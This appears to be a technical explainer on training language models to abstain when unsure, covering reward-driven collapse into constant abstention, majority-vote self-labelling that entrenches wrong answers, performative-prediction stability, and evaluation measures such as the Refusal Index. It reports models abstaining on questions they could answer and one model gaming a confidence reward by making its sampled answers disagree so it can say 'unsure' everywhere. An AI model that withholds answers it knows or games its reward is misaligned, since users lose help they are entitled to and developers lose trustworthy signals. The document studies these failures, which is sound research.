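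Dividing the number of right answers by the number of attempts also works if there are enough attempts. At an abstention rate of 97%, however, ten samples will include no attempts 74% of the time. The method overstates the success rate if the model tends to abstain when its guess would have been wrong.

### Collapse into constant abstention

Reinforcement learning that gives abstention a reward of zero is partly protected, because each update compares right answers with wrong ones and leaves out the abstentions. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues found that the share of abstentions rose during training in groups of responses that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with at least one right answer.

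This is the intended pattern, but a model can still keep abstaining on individual questions it could answer. If it abstains 90% of the time on a question it could answer correctly 60% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no right answer in 61% of cases. Most of those groups consist entirely of abstentions, so every response earns the same reward and the update changes nothing. The model can recover as long as it still sometimes attempts an answer. In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, abstention on the easier puzzles faded when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 points but became constant when it was 20. Perhaps the model's success rate never reached the required 95%, or perhaps the model stopped answering before it could improve that far.

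Wrongly rejecting right answers has the same effect as counting abstentions as failures. If a grader rejects one right answer in six, a true success rate of 0.6 again looks like 0.5. TruthRL's starting model got 48.8% of the CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, its average reward turns negative once the grader rejects more than about 5% of right answers. A model that couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones would then do best by never answering.

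This may be why training with the rule-based grader produced a model that almost always abstained. It answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly and practically none correctly, so it withheld nearly everything the original model could answer.

A model can also collapse by making its own answers disagree. The method in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* rewards the model for saying "sure" if at least five of ten sampled answers share a meaning, and for saying "unsure", which counts as abstaining, if not. A model can earn the full confidence reward without knowing anything, either by giving the same answer every time and saying "sure" or by giving ten different answers and saying "unsure" each time. The researchers added a reward for correctness to prevent the first. When they removed it, the model did the second and abstained on almost all questions. Comparing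 the answers with a reference fixes this because the model can't change the reference.

### When agreement stands in for truth

Suppose a model answers the dwarf question with "Thorin" 60% of the time and "Gimli" 40%, and the correct answer is "Gimli". If the developer scores the model against a reference answer, its success rate is 0.4, below the 0.5 threshold, so the question counts as unknown. If the developer has no reference and uses the model's most common answer as the label, the question counts as known and "Thorin" counts as right.

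Training then makes the mistake more common. Let p be the probability of "Thorin". If that answer earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, the average push towards it is p(1 − p), which is positive until p reaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward, the probability of the initially most common answer converges to 1, whether or not the answer is true. With nine samples per question, "Thorin" wins the vote 73% of the time when p is 0.6 and 98% of the time when p is 0.8. When p reaches 0.9, confidence based on agreement is 90%, but the success rate is at most 10%.

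Most experiments on this use mathematics problems, where majority voting often replaces an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained on its own majority votes roughly doubled its performance on held-out tests at its peak, but performance could collapse with longer training. In an extreme example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a model answered "0" to different questions and received full reward each time.

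The reward can't be used to detect this, since it is highest when the answers have become uniform. Rahman and colleagues found something similar when they deliberately put wrong answers in the answer key. When Llama models were trained on mathematics, the training reward followed almost the same curve regardless of the share of wrong labels, but performance on new problems declined once half or more of the labels were wrong.

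Agreement among a model's samples that rises too fast may be a warning sign. *From the Inside Out* (2026) measured the share of samples that gave the most common answer while Qwen2.5-7B trained on competition problems. This share rose much faster with voted labels than with true ones. The researchers conclude that voting favours consistent wrong answers, but a rise in agreement alone can't show that, because agreement also rises when a model gives right answers more consistently. To distinguish these cases, a developer needs some questions with reference answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that a small validation set of such questions was enough to stop training near peak performance.

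Other safeguards try to catch a false consensus without reference answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checks labels across a question and a rephrasing of it. In its experiments, majority-vote accuracy fell sharply under ordinary voting but stayed stable with the cross-check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers disappear from the votes. The survey also notes that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers. A model that believes Obama was born in Chicago will probably say so however the question is phrased.

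### Do wrong votes cancel out?

The argument about "Thorin" treats one question in isolation, but a training step combines many questions and changes weights that they all share. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that at practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore hardly affects its own question, and wrong labels do harm mainly if many of them push the model in the same direction.

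They prove a formula for the part of the update that points away from the update true labels would give, measured relative to the size of that true update:

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority label. s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the true-label contributions, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely each kind aligns across questions. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R falls from 0.22 with 256 questions to 0.02 with 25,600. If the errors align as closely as the true-label contributions (ρ_e = 0.02), R falls only from 0.35 to about 0.30 over the same range, and larger batches cannot remove the rest.

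To test this, Wilson and colleagues changed the rewards on one fixed set of answers. The last column shows how closely the update's expected direction matches that of true labels, where 1 means the same direction:

| How the rewards differ from the truth | Share wrong | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| Errors that favour short answers | 20% | 0.29 |
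| Random errors | 31% | 1.04 |
| Errors that favour short answers | 31% | −0.13 |

The values above 1 come from estimation error. Mistakes that followed a common rule could reverse the direction, while random mistakes at the same rate left it intact.

Training on majority-vote labels can correct some wrong majority answers. A 4-billion-parameter model had a wrong majority answer on 66 of 134 hard mathematics problems outside the training set. After 20 updates with majority-vote rewards, it had a correct majority on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance would produce. Across 500 problems, true labels raised the share with a correct majority from 74.7% to 84.5%, while voted labels raised it to 77.2%.

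They also found that average agreement with the majority answer exceeded average accuracy by 9 percentage points at the start. This gap grew to 15 points during training on votes but stayed at 9 or 10 with true labels. A developer who used the majority's vote share as the target confidence would therefore have made the model more overconfident as training went on, even though its accuracy was improving.

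Training on abstention labels is probably less robust to labelling errors than training on votes for mathematics answers, because every mistaken "I don't know" label pushes the model towards the same few words, whereas wrong votes push it towards a different answer on each problem. This should make ρ_e large. A strict grader creates this kind of error, which would help explain why rejecting a modest number of answers can lead a model to abstain on nearly everything. This is an inference from the theory, and Wilson and colleagues did not test abstention. They expect voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions and on questions that training revisits many times. Their runs were short, so their results don't contradict the collapses that others saw in longer training.

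Labels from the current model were better than stored ones here too. Votes by a frozen copy of the original model were almost as accurate as the current model's, but produced far less of the true update.

### When does relabelling settle?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this kind of loop before it became an issue for language models. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

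θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

After each round, the distance to the stable model is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters, β is an upper limit on how fast the loss's gradient changes, and γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards.

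Suppose the developer uses squared error to train the model on the question with a success rate of 0.6. The target for q, the probability that the model attempts the question, is the model's last measured success rate on it. Then γ and β are both 2, so the theorem's condition is ε < 1.

| How the developer measures success | Measured rate | ε | Values of q in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
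| Abstentions count as failures | 0.6q | 0.6 | 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22, 0.13, … |
| The model has to answer | 0.6 | 0 | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, … |

Both loops satisfy the condition and converge, but convergence is not evidence that the labels are right. The first loop converges to zero, where the model never attempts a question it could usually get right. The label then matches the model's measured success exactly, so more relabelling will not change it. Forcing the model to answer removes the feedback, because measured success no longer depends on how often the model abstains.

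Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model is not always the best one, even when judged by its loss on the data it produces. But the stable and best models must be close if the loss is strongly convex and changes only gradually with the data.

With a threshold, repeated retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5 and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Relabelling could cause the same alternation if a developer taught the model only the facts labelled unknown and the model forgot the others in the meantime. In the earlier abstention table, the threshold instead produced two stable states, one where the model always answers and one where it never does.

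Language model training violates the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights.
- A cut-off between "answer" and "I don't know" makes the data jump after a tiny change in the model, so no finite ε applies.
- The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Developers change the training questions, prompts and graders between rounds.
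- Each round is supposed to find the exact minimum, whereas real training stops early. A version of the theorem for single gradient steps needs an even smaller ε.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if the loss isn't strongly convex or ε is too large. But *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses that aren't convex in the weights, under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model.

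*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the need for any such assumption by allowing a mixture of models. Its theorem covers any learning algorithm whose average regret, measured against the best fixed model on the same data, shrinks to zero. If a developer picks one of the algorithm's successive models at random for each use, the mixture is approximately stable, even with thresholds. This is of limited practical help for language models because developers usually release one checkpoint, gradient descent has no general guarantee of low regret on a neural network, and a stable mixture could still abstain too much.

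Wei and colleagues' model moved towards false confidence in its fourth round of preference training. Averaged over four question sets, it answered 44.3% of questions correctly and 31.7% wrongly after the third round, and abstained on 24.0%. After the fourth, it answered 40.8% correctly and 42.8% wrongly, and abstained on 16.4%. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the model would have recovered, kept getting worse or gone back and forth.

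### Judging a model by what it used to know

Many evaluations would miss these failures because they sort test questions by what the model knew before training. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* counts a question as known if the initial model answered it correctly. Its scoring table has no entry for an initially unknown question that the trained model answers correctly.

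Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 59.4% during training on ParaRel, so at least 10.6% of the test questions went from wrong to right. That is about a fifth of the questions labelled unknown in the evaluation.

Suppose a model could answer 50 of 100 test questions before training and can answer 65 now. One checkpoint answers all 65 and abstains on the rest. Another answers the original 50 and abstains on everything else, including the 15 it has learned. The paper's reliability score combines how well a model answers known questions with how well it declines unknown ones:

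| Checkpoint | Right answers | Score by initial knowledge | Score by current knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 65 | 65 | 100% | 100% |
| Still abstains on the 15 it has learned | 50 | 100% | 85% |

Sorting by initial knowledge completely hides the false ignorance. If an evaluator counts the 15 new right answers as failures to abstain, the first checkpoint scores 85% and the second 100%, so the more useful model looks worse. The same method also penalises a model that has forgotten a fact and correctly says "I don't know", because the evaluation records an unnecessary refusal.

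The Truthful Helpfulness Score avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the model could have answered the questions it refused.

### Asking again without the option to abstain

A forced-answer test shows this directly. The evaluator first lets the checkpoint answer or abstain, then takes the questions it declined and asks the same checkpoint again with a prompt that requires an answer. For example, the results for 100 questions could be:

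| First response | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered voluntarily (60) | 45 | 15 |
| Abstained, then had to answer (40) | 10 | 30 |

The 15 voluntary errors may reflect false confidence, and the 10 withheld right answers may reflect false ignorance. But one forced answer per question doesn't show how much false ignorance there is. The model may reliably answer 10 of the declined questions and fail on the other 30, or it may have a one-in-four chance on all 40. In the second case, it should abstain on all 40 if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. The evaluator can distinguish these cases only by forcing several answers to each question. The wording of the second prompt also matters, because a model that has learned to abstain may do so even when told to answer, and the evaluator shouldn't count those responses as wrong.

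Repeating the test on successive checkpoints helps to identify what has changed. These are the patterns one would expect, where agreement means the share of forced answers that match the most common one:

| Change since the last checkpoint | Forced accuracy | Voluntary answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned more answers | Rises | More | Rises |
| The model forgot answers and now guesses | Falls | About the same | Usually falls |
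| Self-confirming ignorance | Stays the same | Fewer | Stays the same |
| Self-confirming error | Stays the same or falls | The same or more | Rises |

The first and last rows look alike without reference answers, which is another reason to keep some questions with references out of the relabelling loop.

### The Refusal Index

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, combine the two passes into a single measure of what they call knowledge-aware refusal. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to what it knows.

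Two passes give only yes-or-no results, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation with a statistical model. They assume that each question has two hidden values, one for the tendency to refuse and one for the tendency to err, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A refusal or an error occurs when the corresponding value exceeds a cut-off. They choose the ρ that best fits the four counts in a table like the one above and convert it:

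Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

For the 100 questions above, ρ is about 0.70 and the index is about 0.69. If the model had refused 40 questions at random, it would have been wrong on 18 of them on average, and the index would be about 0.

The formal definition counts a refusal as an error, so a model that refused at random could still show a positive correlation. The estimation method avoids this by using the forced answers.

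The index is designed to stay the same when a model merely becomes more or less cautious. Pan and colleagues tested this on five models with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusal. The index varied by 9% of its average value, compared with 22% for the F-score commonly used with the SimpleQA questions. It was less stable for Gemma-3-12B, where it varied by 23%. The index also correlated strongly (0.85) with a much more compute-intensive measure based on 100 samples per question.

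Across 16 models from 2024 and 2025, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index. Claude models scored highest, while the Gemini and GPT-4.1 models scored lower than their accuracy would predict. The index's ranking of models was only moderately consistent across test settings, with an agreement of 0.47, compared with 0.25 for random rankings and 0.90 for the F-score. But much of the F-score's consistency came from differences in accuracy and refusal rate. With those effects removed, the index was more consistent, at 0.49 compared with 0.39 for the F-score.

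The index does not depend on the overall refusal rate, so it can miss the failures that relabelling causes. A model that refuses 90% of questions can score 1 if the other 10% are the ones it knows best, even if it could have answered half of those it refused. To detect self-confirming ignorance, an evaluator has to report the accuracy of the forced answers alongside the index.

A low index also doesn't show whether the model is unable to identify the questions it will get wrong, or identifies them and answers anyway. Li and Gu separated the two in their experiments with missing premises, where the untrained model often noted the missing premise and still answered. New labels about what the model knows would not correct that behaviour, because the model had already detected the gap.
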